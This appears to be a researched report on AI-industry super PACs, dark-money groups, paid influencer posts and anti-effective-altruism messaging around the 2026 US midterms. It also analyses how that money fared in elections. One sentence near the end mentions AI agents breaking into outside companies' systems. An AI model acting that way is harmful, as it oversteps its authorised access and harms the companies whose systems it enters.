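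The network's two other bodies are Building the Future, a super PAC for candidates who favour data centres, and Build American AI, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI policy. Building the Future began running ads only in mid-October 2026.

Super PACs must tell the FEC who gives them money. They must also name everyone they pay more than $200 in a year, with the date, amount and purpose. But they report on a schedule, so voters may see an ad before they can find out who paid for it. Building the Future reported no donations up to 30 September, but two weeks later it was spending hundreds of thousands of dollars on a Senate race in South Carolina.

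Build American AI is a dark-money group, so its donors can stay secret. NOTUS explains that such a group can praise or attack a candidate by name as long as it avoids phrases such as "vote for" or "defeat", and that its annual tax filing gives only the total it raised. Leading the Future gave Build American AI $500,000 in October 2025, a donation that is public because Leading the Future had to report it.

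### The Delaware companies

On 5 May 2026 the watchdog group Campaign Legal Center (2026) complained to the FEC that Think Big and American Mission were hiding the names of the people they paid. Think Big had sent 97 percent of its spending to Lantern Production Consultants, and American Mission had sent about 95 percent to Summit Ridge Media Group. Both companies were formed in Delaware on 30 October 2025 and gave a mail centre in Nevada as their address. Neither had a website or any known client outside the network, yet between them they supposedly did everything from polling to television advertising.

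A committee does not have to name its vendor's subcontractors if the vendor is a separate business. In 1983 the FEC described such a business as one that does not share staff with the committee, negotiates its contract at arm's length, and expects to have other clients. If a vendor merely passes money along, the committee must name the final recipients.

The rule helps outsiders notice when a super PAC and a candidate's campaign use the same consultant, through whom they could illegally coordinate. Committees have also used middlemen to avoid embarrassment. In an earlier case that Campaign Legal Center cites, the Senate candidate Woody Jenkins admitted paying a phone-bank company through his advertising agency because the company had ties to the white supremacist David Duke.

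The evidence that Lantern and Summit Ridge are shells is strong but circumstantial. The law is less settled. Campaign Legal Center acknowledges in a footnote that three FEC commissioners voted to dismiss a similar complaint in 2022, on a narrower reading of the rule, and that a lawsuit over the dismissal is ongoing.

By late October 2026 the two companies had received $38.7 million, according to figures from The Intercept summarised in Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026). Leading the Future says its methods are legal. The FEC cannot act on the complaint because it lacks a quorum.

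### Who gave what

Leading the Future's *Report of Receipts and Disbursements* (2026) lists donors for 2025, and Citation Needed's tally adds later gifts.

| Donor | Amount | Date | Recipient |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, through their firm | $12.5 million each | 22 August 2025 | Leading the Future |
| Perplexity | $100,000 | 22 August 2025 | Leading the Future |
| Greg and Anna Brockman | $12.5 million each | 12 September 2025 | Leading the Future |
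| Ron Conway | $500,000 | 21 October 2025 | Think Big |
| Joe Lonsdale, through his company | $250,000 | By 31 December 2025 | American Mission |
| Andreessen and Horowitz, through their firm | $12.5 million each | 11 February 2026 | Leading the Future |

These gifts add up to $75.85 million, and 99 percent of the money came from four people. Andreessen and Horowitz had given $25 million each by the election in November 2026, together two-thirds of the total. Press reports of the launch also listed Perplexity, which gave about 0.1 percent. So Leading the Future is more a project of one venture capital firm and one couple than an alliance of the AI industry. OpenAI gave nothing in its own name, but *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground* (Hashim and Irwin, 2026) says that OpenAI's head of global affairs, Chris Lehane, helped found the group.

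### Why the published totals disagree

News reports have put the network's funds at from $50 million to $140 million. The lower figures come from FEC filings. The main super PAC received $50.1 million in contributions in 2025, and Conway's and Lonsdale's gifts to the affiliates bring that to $50.85 million, close to the $50.8 million in Bloomberg Government's *Andreessen, Horowitz Fuel AI Industry’s $51 Million Midterm Haul* (2026). The second $25 million from Andreessen and Horowitz explains the $75 million in later reports, including Transformer's *AI Campaign Finance Tracker* (2026). Citation Needed gives a combined $80.8 million, but that seems to count $5 million twice, once when the main super PAC received it and again when Think Big did.

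The higher figures come from the group itself. It said that it and its affiliates, including nonprofits, raised $125 million in 2025, $74 million more than the super PACs reported. Some of the difference may have gone to Build American AI, whose receipts outsiders can't check, and some was probably money that donors had promised but not yet paid.

Leading the Future said it raised $15 million in the first quarter of 2026, bringing its total to $140 million, according to Benzinga. But Axios' *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up* reports that the group's main super PAC alone received $25 million that quarter. Both figures can be correct only if the group had already counted at least $10 million of that money in 2025, before receiving it.

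The group's cash is a second reason to doubt that donors had paid the extra $74 million. It said it had $70 million on hand at the start of 2026, of which its super PACs held $49.6 million, so about $20 million was elsewhere. If donors had paid the $74 million, the nonprofits must have spent about $54 million of it in under five months. That is possible, but it would be a very large sum to spend on a campaign a year before the election.

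Campaign Legal Center also gives a total of $125 million, but it counts $50 million twice. It lists $50 million from Andreessen Horowitz and another $25 million from each of the firm's two founders. In the FEC report, the founders' gifts are the firm's gift divided between them. Koltai (2026), in *Inside the Secretive World of Campaign Ads Funded by AI Super PACs*, also attributes $125 million to the FEC filings, apparently for the same reason. The error is easy to miss because the total happens to match Leading the Future's own figure. Nobody involved has much reason to correct it, either, since a large figure makes the fund more frightening to candidates and makes a better story for people who want the public to worry about the industry's influence.

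### The money stops

The main super PAC appears to have received no large gift after February 2026. Hashim and Irwin report that it received no new donations between July and September, the last full quarter before the election.

Two of its best-known backers had second thoughts. Brockman told OpenAI's staff that he had no plans to give a second $25 million and called the matter "so much of a distraction" (Stan, 2026, *Greg Brockman backs out of a second $25m donation*). Employees had objected to his support for the group. Hashim and Irwin, whose newsletter Transformer is openly critical of Leading the Future, think their reporting encouraged the objections. Jay Carney, who works for Conway, said Conway regretted giving anything.

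Andreessen and Horowitz do not seem to have said anything similar. The network had enough money. Hashim and Irwin thought it had over $20 million left in mid-October, while The Intercept put the figure at $34 million. Its problem was that almost nobody had joined the original four donors.

### Public First and Anthropic's condition

Public First began some months after Leading the Future, to oppose it. Carson, one of its founders, is a former Democratic congressman from Oklahoma. Public First also has a super PAC for each party, Jobs and Democracy for Democrats and Defending Our Values for Republicans, plus a bipartisan one called Public First PAC. In July 2026 it started a $15 million project to win conservatives over to AI safeguards (Baeza Garcia, 2026, *AI watchdog Public First Action launches $15 million conservative AI project*).

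The main body in Leading the Future's network is a super PAC, so its large donors are public. Public First's network campaigns for transparency in AI, but its main body is a nonprofit, Public First Action, which can keep its donors secret. Public First Action said it had raised $80 million by the end of June 2026. Its only disclosed donor at that point was Anthropic, which had announced a $20 million gift in February, so the public could not tell where the other $60 million came from. Carson says that employees of OpenAI and Google are among the donors.

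Anthropic said it did not want to "sit on the sidelines" while others spent heavily against regulation. By November it had given Public First Action $40 million, on the condition that the group spend the money on educating the public about AI policy and not on elections. Public First Action can easily meet this condition, because it has passed only about $24 million to its super PACs, much less than it raised from other donors. But the condition matters less than it seems to, because every dollar Anthropic gives for public education frees another donor's dollar for elections.

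Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, also gave $1 million directly to Public First PAC, and employees of Anthropic, Google and OpenAI together gave more than $2 million, according to Axios' *Pro-AI super PAC keeps $31M ready for the midterms*.

White thinks the fight between the networks "really mirrors the corporate competition between OpenAI and Anthropic". Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry’s Influence Operation* (2026) describes both networks as parts of a single effort by a rich industry to buy influence. Each view has some merit, but neither explains why OpenAI employees would pay to oppose their own president. Some of them presumably just disagree with him about AI.

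### Meta and the smaller groups

Meta has stayed out of both networks and set up its own super PACs to influence AI policy in individual states. One works in Texas. Particle News reports that Meta planned to put tens of millions of dollars into another, Mobilizing Economic Transformation Across California. Meta and Google also jointly support a super PAC for races in the California legislature. Spending at the state level makes sense for a company that expects Congress to leave AI law to the states for some time.

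David Sacks, the White House adviser who accused Anthropic of regulatory capture, backs Innovation Council Action, a nonprofit that planned to score members of Congress on their support for President Trump's AI agenda. Leading the Future had expected to agree with Sacks on most things, but it also helps Democrats, few of whom would score well on loyalty to Trump.

On the other side, tech workers fund Guardrails Alliance, which Democratic organisers founded. The cryptocurrency billionaire Chris Larsen started a super PAC, You Can Push Back, to support Alex Bores, the New York legislator who was Leading the Future's first target.

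### How far apart are they?

Both networks accept some regulation of AI and want to protect children online. They disagree mainly over preemption, though they partly agree there too. Public First has fought every attempt to override state laws without replacing them, but Carson told CNBC that preemption would be "a natural part of our constitutional order" if Congress produced a "comprehensive federal approach". Vlasto denies that Leading the Future opposes state laws and points out that it supported New York's RAISE Act.

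The remaining disagreement is about how strict the rules should be and what Congress must pass before it overrides state laws. Leading the Future supported the RAISE Act only in the milder form that Governor Hochul signed. It then spent about $8 million against Bores, largely because he had wanted the stronger version. Hashim and Irwin say the group also backed preempting state laws without an equivalent federal standard, which Public First would not accept.

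However, the group does not oppose everyone who wants strict limits on AI. In autumn 2026 it spent $200,000 to support Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican who had co-sponsored a bill called the AI Kill Switch Act. It may have approved of his positions on other issues, or it may have wanted an ally in a safe seat.

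## What do the ads and paid posts tell the public?

The two networks' election ads in 2026 often did not mention AI at all. Koltai, a researcher at the investigative newsroom Bellingcat, found this by analysing more than 300 online video ad campaigns for and against candidates in the midterms. She used Google's public archive of political advertising, for dates between 1 January and 23 October. The archive holds only ads that ran through Google, which includes YouTube, but reporters who followed television ads found much the same.

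The ads' message instead varied by district. In Texas, American Mission, the Republican arm of Leading the Future, called the congressional candidate Chris Gober a "MAGA warrior", after President Trump's slogan "Make America Great Again". In Utah, the Democratic arm, Think Big, told voters they could trust Ben McAdams because he had "fought back against MAGA". Leading the Future funded both ads. They can't both reflect what the network thinks of Trump, although it is consistent for an industry to want friends in both parties.

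The Gober ad also called him a "Trump conservative" who "knows how to win a fight". Its closest reference to AI was to his support for technology investment in Texas to "defeat China". The Texas Tribune reported in March 2026 that American Mission had spent about $372,000 showing the ad across the district. By late February the group had spent about $747,000 on Gober in all, and it accounted for nearly half of all advertising for him in the primary.

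Other ads were just as vague. One for Jessica Steinmann, another Texas Republican, promised that she would "promote and advance American innovation", among other priorities. Another, described in a report on the news syndication site ArcaMax, praised Val Hoyle, a Democratic congresswoman from Oregon, for standing up to "big pharma". The reporter thought such ads were so generic that an AI might have written them. According to NBC News, early ads from the two networks dealt with immigration enforcement, Trump and health care.

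Think Big's ads against Alex Bores, a New York legislator, are the most striking case, because the network had singled him out for his work on an AI law. *The Influence Machine*, a personal newsletter, quotes their accusation that he was "enabling ICE and powering their deportations". Bores had once worked for Palantir, a data company that supplies ICE, the federal immigration enforcement agency. The newsletter notes that Joe Lonsdale, one of the network's donors, co-founded Palantir. Lonsdale's donation went to the network's Republican arm, so he did not directly pay for the ads, but the network was evidently willing to attack a man for having worked at a donor's company.

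### What silence about AI can achieve

An ad that never mentions AI can hardly start a cascade of belief about it. Someone who has watched the Gober ad ten times will easily remember that Gober likes Trump. But he will have seen no example of AI doing good, and nothing that makes its dangers more salient. The ad also gives him no new reason to think his neighbours are relaxed about AI, and nothing about it to repeat to them.

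The spending makes much more sense as an ordinary purchase of influence. Brian Roberts, who teaches government at the University of Texas at Austin, told The Texas Tribune that the AI groups were backing candidates who already agreed with them, in order "to elect kindred spirits". Many of those candidates set out their views on AI on their websites, where donors would look but few voters would. The ads then only had to get them elected, and in a Republican primary in Texas, loyalty to Trump is a better selling point than AI. NBC News notes that groups in other areas use the same tactic. The choice of races also fits this reading. Contested general election races get the most public attention, but according to Sledge, they had received only 5 percent of the AI super PACs' direct spending by the end of October.

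The ads may still have influenced what politicians say about AI, since candidates usually know who is spending money on them. Ian Vandewalker, who studies money in politics at the Brennan Center for Justice, expects that members of Congress will at least listen to the industry and "may be afraid of making them angry". *The Influence Machine* repeats a claim that people in Washington were advising members of Congress not to take pro-safety positions. The claim is weak evidence because it comes from unnamed contacts through a LessWrong post, but it is consistent with the spending working as a threat.

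The ads' silence about AI may calm people, but it does not give them a belief to pass on, so a group that hopes voters will think about something else is not trying to start a cascade. The silence may still be shrewd, since an ad praising AI would remind viewers of a technology that many of them dislike. The Texas Tribune suggests a similar motive when it connects the silence to polls showing that most voters are sceptical of AI.

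Public First's affiliates also ran ads that sounded friendly or hostile to Trump depending on the audience. Defending Our Values spent almost $480,000 on the Texas Republican Carlos De La Cruz before the March primary, and Jobs and Democracy spent close to $150,000 on the Texas Democrat Colin Allred. The ads for these two men that Koltai reproduces do not mention AI, so voters who agreed with Public First about safeguards would not have learned from them that the candidates did too.

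### Build American AI and the data centres

Build American AI, the dark-money nonprofit in Leading the Future's network, talks openly about AI. On 31 August 2026 it announced a campaign in favour of data centres, the buildings full of computers that AI companies need to train and run their models. *AI advocacy group launches data center push in battleground states* (Curi, 2026) reported that the group had about $50 million on hand and planned to spend millions on advertising, research, press coverage and grassroots work, beginning in Kansas, Ohio and Wisconsin. If Leading the Future's account of its finances in January was right, Build American AI could have had only about $20 million then, so most of the $50 million must have arrived during 2026.

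The group has not said how much of the money it meant to spend in the three states. *The propaganda campaign to convince you to love data centers* (Ecarma, 2026), a hostile account, says the group was spending tens of millions of dollars, but the published figure of that size is its bank balance. That balance was larger than the network's total spending on candidates, which *AI Money Floods State Fights Over Data Centers* (Moore, 2026) put at just over $28 million in early September.

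Moore explains why these states mattered. In Kansas, candidates for governor in both parties had argued over a moratorium on new data centres. In Ohio, data centres had become an issue in a close Senate race, and OpenAI was planning a very large one in central Ohio. In Wisconsin, data centres were a prominent issue in the governor's race, and OpenAI planned a $15 billion site at Port Washington. Build American AI said it was focusing for now on issues rather than particular races. Its campaign began nine weeks before the election, though the group also said it would expand the campaign as legislatures drafted bills for 2027.

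The main theme of the posts is jobs. One says that "Data centers are not evil" and calls them "job providers". Another defends the workers who build them and says "their jobs are not temporary". Ecarma replies that most of the direct jobs are in construction and end when the building is finished, and that even a large site usually needs fewer than 200 permanent staff. Both statements can be true in a sense, since an electrician who moves between sites has steady work for as long as the boom lasts. But a town that approves a data centre keeps only the permanent jobs, and a resident who reads the post will probably expect more of these than the town will get.

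The second theme is China. Some ads show flags and say that "America must lead the AI race". A third group asks people to sign a letter to Congress demanding a national AI plan. One of these ads warns that when rules vary from state to state, "innovation grinds to a halt". Investors had been making this argument for preemption since 2025, and the ads shorten it for Facebook. Like the election ads, the issue ads change with the audience. Some attack Wall Street and promise "a more inclusive economy", with stock photographs of young Black professionals.

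The campaign's best argument is about local benefit. Opponents of data centres often complain about electricity bills, and Build American AI says companies should pay for what they consume. It praised the approach of Greg Abbott, the Republican governor of Texas, who had spoken harshly about data centres, wanted companies to cover their own infrastructure costs, and had paused new grid approvals until an audit was finished. Endorsing such terms is a concession for an industry group. If companies do pay for their own power lines and also pay local taxes, residents may well benefit overall, and a resident who rejects a site because of a story about someone else's bill may be misled by the availability heuristic.

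Build American AI also criticises its opponents. It told Bloomberg that the stakes were too high to let "the loudest and most extreme voices" decide the country's future, a statement quoted with some scorn in Wilkins (2026), *Billionaires Pouring Money Into Ads About How AI Data Centers Are Actually Good*. In posts that Ecarma collected, the group accused critics of "betting against America" and said foreign adversaries had helped fuel a "data center panic". It claimed that "China-aligned networks" had helped stall $23.6 billion of AI infrastructure in 14 states. The claim rests on a report about protests by a small leftist organisation based in California, which Ecarma calls dubious. According to a poll that Moore cites, three-quarters of Americans would oppose a data centre near their home. Foreign sympathisers may have encouraged some protests, but a small organisation could not plausibly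 have caused opposition on that scale.

This is much closer to the conduct Kuran and Sunstein describe. The group selects memorable claims, pays to promote them, and suggests that people who disagree are extreme, disloyal or duped by a foreign power. It also tries to calm people about one danger by alarming them about another, as companies campaigning for tort reform did when they publicised runaway juries.

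The group's data-centre ads promote the belief that data centres are good for the places that get them. The ads cover jobs, bills and China but don't mention catastrophe, so someone could accept every word and still think that advanced AI may kill everyone. The group also wants to persuade people that AI will help workers and not replace them, which answers one of the five fears in Andreessen's 2023 essay.

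Earlier in the year, Build American AI spent more than half a million dollars on a list of followers, according to Moore, who credits the newsletter Transformer with the discovery. Political groups often buy contact lists, and a bought list can still lead to real supporters. But a group misleads people if it presents the names as a movement that formed by itself, because legislators and reporters may then take the number as a sign of what the public believes.

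The Data Center Coalition, the industry's largest trade association, was active in this field before Build American AI. Since 2024 it has set up advocacy groups in eight states under names such as Virginia Connects and Connected Georgia. The names do not show that one trade association is behind all of the groups. Their ads in five states had received nearly 54 million views on YouTube by September 2026. One person can account for several views, and someone who sits through an ad before a video does not necessarily take it in.

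### Influencers and tracked links

Paid posts can be harder to recognize than ads. On 16 November 2026, Model Republic's *Who paid right-wing influencers to promote Nvidia chip sales to China?* reported that, over more than a year, someone had probably paid more than 80 influencers on X to promote articles about AI, mostly without telling their readers. Model Republic belongs to the Midas Project, a watchdog group that campaigns for AI companies to be more open and keep their safety promises. It is therefore a party to the dispute, though it published its data for others to check.

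Its reporter, Philip Dowdell, inferred the payments from the links in the posts. A reader who clicked on one usually passed through two addresses in a fraction of a second before reaching the article. The first was an ordinary shortened link. The second, at mycreator.studio, contained codes for the influencer and the campaign, so that somebody could count the clicks each influencer brought in.

Several facts connect that site to Urban Legend, a right-wing influencer marketing firm. Many of the links lead to pages whose web addresses give "urban_legend" as the visitor's source. In 2022 WIRED identified another address that the firm used, and links to it were passing through mycreator.studio by 2021. A December 2023 copy of the firm's software contains its contract with influencers, under which they "will be paid fees for Conversions", such as clicks, sign-ups or donations. One influencer who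 had shared more than a hundred of the tracked links also posted an invitation to become "a paid influencer", with a referral link to Urban Legend.

This is good evidence that the influencers took part in a scheme that pays for clicks. It doesn't prove that any particular post earned money, and it gives little indication of who the clients were. Urban Legend declined to comment.

Some of the articles may have been paid for too. Trending Politics had filed four of its five promoted pieces under "Sponsored" or "Sponsored Plus". Lyceum, a site that opened in June 2026, published several unsigned policy editorials in its first two months, and Urban Legend's influencers promoted all of them. Upward News, which sells advertisements in the form of editorials, ran an unsigned piece praising the sale of Nvidia's chips to China. Urban Legend created its first link to it within two and a half hours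 after it was published. None of the three sites answered Model Republic's questions.

The only documented connection to Build American AI is one post, which disclosed that it was an ad and named the group. The group, or someone acting for it, probably used the service at least once. The connection to Innovation Council Action, the nonprofit that David Sacks backs, is weaker. Several campaigns promoted articles by Jordan Schachtel, the nonprofit's senior policy adviser, but other people could have paid to spread his work. Nvidia would have gained from the posts about chip sales, and from others that promoted its letter on open-weight models, but that doesn't prove it paid for them.

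Dowdell found at least two dozen campaigns about AI, with no single message. The most common themes were that Anthropic and OpenAI are "woke" and out of step with the Trump administration, and that the administration is right about China and chips. Much of the rest attacked "AI doomers" and regulation, though three of the promoted articles were cautious about AI. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president and one of Leading the Future's largest donors, is unlikely to have sponsored the articles that attack OpenAI. Urban Legend has many clients, some with opposing aims, and most of the more than 8,000 posts that Dowdell traced through the site were unrelated to AI.

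The posts still matter more to the theory than their number suggests, because readers cannot tell how many separate opinions they represent. In Kuran and Sunstein's example of the waste dump, Entin believes in the danger because all his friends do. If one advertiser had paid his friends to say so, he would be counting a single opinion many times. A reader who follows ten of these influencers and sees them all mock "doomers" in the same week could make the same mistake. An openly labelled ad is much less likely to mislead readers in this way, because they know that someone paid for the opinion. It is unknown how many readers the posts persuaded, or whether unpaid accounts took up the phrases.

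### The administration against effective altruism

In September 2026 the Trump administration began its own campaign, just after several leaders of AI companies had called for slower development because of catastrophic risks. Trump responded on social media by calling the fear of AI a hoax and comparing it to the investigation of his links to Russia. He told Jensen Huang, then the chief executive of the chip company Nvidia, "The robots will not be taking over". *This obscure philosophy has become Trump's new AI bogeyman* (Scribner, 2026) describes how officials then began attacking effective altruism, the charitable movement from which e/acc took the word "effective". The Defense Department posted the slogan "Americanism, not effective altruism". Emil Michael, one of its under secretaries, called the ideology behind the push for AI safety "pretty dystopian", and Sacks spoke of a "Doomer Industrial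 Complex".

Gold (2026), in *Behind the Trump administration’s pro-AI meme campaign*, a report for the news site Semafor, likewise reports that the administration was casting effective altruists as the enemy. A week later, Curi and Caputo (2026), in *Trump allies open new front on Anthropic CEO*, published details of a memo circulating in the White House. Its author, a political adviser to Trump who did not work there, claimed that effective altruism "built the AI-doom pipeline" and ranks "shrimp over families", a reference to some members' concern for animals. The adviser also named Dario Amodei of Anthropic as one of the people who built the movement's network.

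Parts of this are true. Groups linked to effective altruism have paid for research on AI safety for years, and Anthropic's early staff and funders had many ties to the movement. Critics of effective altruism include Democrats as well as Trump's allies. But Amodei says he is not a member of the movement, and his sister Daniela, Anthropic's president, has said she doesn't "identify with that terminology". The memo also mentions abortion, veganism and civil rights for digital minds, but doesn't directly tie any of them to Amodei.

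The administration's substantive argument is that caution would let China overtake the United States, but the memes and the memo mostly attach the fear of AI to a small group that Trump's voters are likely to find strange. A Republican who shares the fear then has to worry about seeming strange too. Forlini (2026), in *How ‘Effective Altruism’ went from fringe philosophy to Trump's AI villain*, reads the campaign as an attempt to discredit public anxiety before it turns into law. By then, Republicans and Democrats had begun to agree on some AI rules, and the campaign could disrupt that agreement. Of all the messages aimed at the public in 2026, this one relied most openly on social pressure. It came from the government, and there is no sign that Leading the Future was involved.

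The message is weak reassurance because it draws attention to the danger. Few Americans had heard of effective altruism, and Forlini wonders whether the attacks would give the movement the largest platform it had ever had. A president who says that robots won't take over also reminds people that some experts think they might. Describing the warnings as the work of a fringe movement also doesn't fit who was giving them. Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk had all called for AI development to slow down after AI agents broke into outside companies' systems. The memo's complaints about shrimp had no bearing on whether those break-ins were a reason to worry.

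## Did the money win elections in 2026?

Leading the Future faced its first tests in the March 2026 primaries in Texas, North Carolina and Illinois, and claimed victories in all three states. In North Carolina's 1st District, for example, it spent $509,000 on Laurie Buckhout, who won the Republican nomination, as White reports in *Crypto and AI’s $250 million election goes sideways* (2026). By late June the network had taken part in nearly 30 races, according to Axios' *AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail*.

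White, in *Election results*, found that primary spending by crypto and AI super PACs, taken together, achieved its aim in 80 of 88 seats. Only 72 percent of the dollars were on the winning side, because the groups won many cheap races and lost some expensive ones. In Illinois, crypto super PACs spent $10.3 million trying to stop Juliana Stratton from winning the Democratic Senate nomination and $2.5 million against La Shawn Ford in a House race, but both won their primaries.

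### The fight over Alex Bores

The most expensive AI contest of the year was the Democratic primary in New York's 12th District, in Manhattan, where Jerry Nadler was giving up his House seat. Leading the Future made Alex Bores its main target because he had co-written the RAISE Act and wanted a stricter version of it. Public First and its allies defended him.

Published spending totals for the race range from $21.3 million to $27 million. Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against Bores according to Stan (2026), in *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*, and $8.2 million according to Hashim and Irwin. Figures for the spending in support of him vary more. Stan reports about $15 million from Public First, which brings the total for the two networks to roughly $23 million. Sledge puts that total at $21.3 million, which leaves only about $13 million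 for Public First.

Public First may have passed the missing $2 million to committees run by other people, as it did in October when it gave $3 million to a super PAC in California. Sledge counted only spending for or against Bores himself, so the money may also have been spent against his rivals. *Anthropic and OpenAI waged a $27 million proxy war* (Rogelberg, 2026) gives the highest total, with $19 million from all the pro-safety super PACs, presumably including Chris Larsen's You Can Push Back, and $8 million on the other side.

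On 23 June Bores lost to Micah Lasher, who won 39 percent of the vote. No AI group had spent heavily on Lasher. In his victory speech, Lasher told "the two big AI companies" that he would not take his cues from either. The remark was good politics but slightly unfair. OpenAI says it has never given to a super PAC, although its president helped pay for the attack on Bores, and Anthropic had barred Public First from spending its donation on elections.

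Lasher also campaigned on AI safety. He had co-sponsored the RAISE Act and supported a moratorium on new data centres, and he later endorsed "aggressive federal regulation" of AI companies. Leading the Future had therefore put more than a quarter of its spending up to mid-October into a race whose winner wanted much the same AI laws as the loser.

Nathan Calvin, the general counsel of Encode AI, a group that campaigns for AI safeguards, thinks the attack on Bores backfired. He told Axios that Bores was polling in single digits before Leading the Future got involved, and that the backlash brought him "within a few thousand votes of a congressional seat". Bores told The Intercept that the spending had drawn attention to AI as an issue.

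Bores did rise, but he also had $19 million of advertising supporting him, and candidates who start in single digits in a crowded primary often rise once voters learn who they are. Calvin's argument is more convincing about money than about voters. Public First would have had less reason to spend so much on one state legislator if Leading the Future hadn't attacked him, so the attack may have helped Bores by provoking his supporters to spend, even if the attack ads themselves cost him votes.

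One close race cannot show whether the attack on Bores worked. If he lost by a few thousand votes, Leading the Future's $8 million of hostile advertising could easily have made the difference. But Lasher was the favourite, and the former mayor Michael Bloomberg put $10 million behind him. Together, Bloomberg's money and Leading the Future's nearly matched the $19 million for Bores. Leading the Future did not claim credit for the defeat. When Axios asked about it, the network's co-founder Josh Vlasto said only that it would keep backing candidates who supported a national framework "with strong and smart guardrails". Calvin took this reticence as a sign that the network knew it had not caused the result.

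Public First did not get what it wanted either. Adam Kovacevich, who runs the technology trade group Chamber of Progress, told Rogelberg that Public First's backers had hoped to say "they elected a vocal AI regulation champion".

### November

After New York, Leading the Future became much more cautious. By 26 October it had spent $7.4 million on the general election, according to figures from The Intercept that Bot Mutiny relays. Stan, citing WIRED, puts the final amount at about $10 million, mostly in safe seats. Rick Claypool of Public Citizen, a group that monitors campaign money, told Sledge that the companies had "underestimated how much the public despises the data center buildout". This is a plausible reason to avoid close races, where a tie to the AI industry might lose a candidate votes. But supporting likely winners was also part of the group's strategy from the start, because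 it earns goodwill from future members of Congress.

South Carolina was the exception. Two super PACs linked to Leading the Future backed the Republican Darline Graham for the Senate, and she lost to the Democrat Annie Andrews, who had nicknamed her "Data Center Darline". Stan says the groups spent $4.8 million on Graham, while White says nearly $4.1 million. White's figure includes Graham's primary runoff, so the runoff can't explain the gap. White published the morning after the election, a day before Stan, and may have missed some late filings.

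Either amount is large compared with a general election budget of about $10 million. So "mostly in safe seats" describes the number of races better than it does the dollars, unless much of Graham's money went into her runoff.

The AI groups had a mixed record in the other competitive races that White could score on 4 November.

| Race | AI money | Result |
|---|---|---|
| South Carolina, Senate | Leading the Future: $4.1 to $4.8 million for Darline Graham (R) | Graham lost |
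| North Carolina, 1st District | Leading the Future: $509,000 for Laurie Buckhout (R) in the primary. Guardrails Alliance: $612,000 against her in the general election | Buckhout lost |
| Alabama, 2nd District | Public First: $960,000 for Rhett Marques (R) in the primary | Marques lost |
| Colorado, 8th District | Public First: $600,000 against Gabe Evans (R). You Can Push Back: $977,000 for Manny Rutinel (D) in the primary | Rutinel won |
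| Nebraska, Senate | Public First: $263,000 for Pete Ricketts (R) in the primary | Ricketts won |
| Michigan, Senate | Alliance for a Better Future: just over $1 million for Mike Rogers (R) | Rogers lost |
| Maine, Senate | Alliance for a Better Future: $810,000 for Susan Collins (R) | Collins lost |
| Iowa, Senate | Alliance for a Better Future: $171,000 for Ashley Hinson (R) | Hinson lost |
| Kansas, Senate | $81,000 for Roger Marshall (R), including an ad from Alliance for a Better Future | Marshall lost |

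White calls Alliance for a Better Future a conservative AI group. Its ad in Kansas promoted AI and warned that left-wing Democrats would regulate it for their own benefit.

White counted twelve competitive races with a result, including three in which only crypto groups had spent money. The side favoured by crypto and AI money lost nine of the twelve, and $74.7 million went to losing causes. More than $64 million of that was crypto money spent on the Ohio Senate election, so the total is weak evidence about AI money. Leading the Future spent on only two of the twelve races, one of them in North Carolina, where it spent only on the primary. Its candidates lost both, but two races are far too few to measure the effect of its money.

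AI super PACs of every kind spent $79 million across 68 House and Senate seats, according to figures Stan cites from White's tracker. Leading the Future had spent $28.4 million by mid-October and spent only a few million more after that. Most of the money therefore came from other groups, many of which favoured stricter rules, so headlines about the failure of "AI money" are partly about the failure of people who wanted AI regulated.

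### What a 92 percent win rate measures

After the election, a spokesman for Fairshake, the crypto super PAC that served as the model for Leading the Future, said it had backed the winner in 86 of 93 races, or about 92 percent. *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (White, 2026) separates those races by how close they were expected to be.

| Type of race | Races | Wins | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
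| Fairshake's candidate was the clear or likely favourite | 74 | 74 | 100% |
| Competitive | 18 | 10 | 56% |
| Both together | 92 | 84 | 91% |

White counted one fewer race and two fewer wins than Fairshake, which leaves eight losses rather than the seven Fairshake admitted. They must have scored at least one race differently. Fairshake may have counted as a success a candidate who won a primary and then lost in November. The difference barely changes the overall rate.

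Fairshake's win rate is weak evidence that its money changed results, because a super PAC whose spending had no effect could expect to do almost as well. If it backed the same 74 favourites and chose sides in the other 18 races by tossing a coin, it could expect 74 wins from the favourites and 9 from the rest. That is 83 wins out of 92, or 90 percent, one fewer than Fairshake won.

Fairshake's record looks worse when measured by dollars, because about half of the $154.5 million it spent went to candidates who lost. It won only one of its four competitive general election races, which implies that it won about 9 of 14 competitive primaries. Money may well have more effect in primaries, because all the candidates belong to the same party and many voters know little about them.

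Even a super PAC's record in close races is a poor measure of its influence. It might lose a race and still have moved the vote by three points, or win one that its candidate was about to win anyway. A better test would compare candidates who had outside money with those who didn't, looking at how each group did against earlier polls or forecasts. Nobody seems to have done this for the AI groups. Their win rates would have the same flaw as Fairshake's because, as Kovacevich points out, they usually supported incumbents, who nearly always win.

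White argues that an industry still benefits from contributing to a sure winner, because the money buys or rewards loyalty. It also raises the win rate that the super PAC can later quote to frighten other politicians.

### The wave

The Democrats won by a wide margin. They took at least seven Senate seats from the Republicans, including those in Kansas and South Carolina, and NBC projected that they would hold at least 258 House seats, their most since 1993 (Friedman, 2026, *What the shockingly large Democratic election sweep means for the tech world*). Friedman treats the result as a rejection of Trump and his party.

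Party explains the results in close races much better than AI money does. Democrats won eleven of White's twelve races, and the exception was Nebraska, where the Republican's main opponent was an independent. Public First did no better than Leading the Future when it backed a Republican in a close House race. Its candidate in Alabama lost even though the state had redrawn the district to favour his party. Public First called the election "a crushing blow to the AI industry's anti-regulatory efforts", but most of the Republicans either side backed in the closest races lost.

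AI may have contributed to the wave itself. Chow (2026) argues in *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms* that anger over data centres helped the Democrats in important races, and on the same day voters rejected data centres in nearly every local ballot measure. Andrews clearly thought the subject would help her in South Carolina. But Democrats also won Senate seats that night in states where AI groups had spent little or nothing, so she might have won without her nickname for Graham.

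Some evidence points against a simple backlash. In Utah's June primaries, Representative Blake Moore beat a challenger who had attacked him for declining to oppose a proposed data centre. Kovacevich said that month that he was not convinced AI was a top priority for voters.

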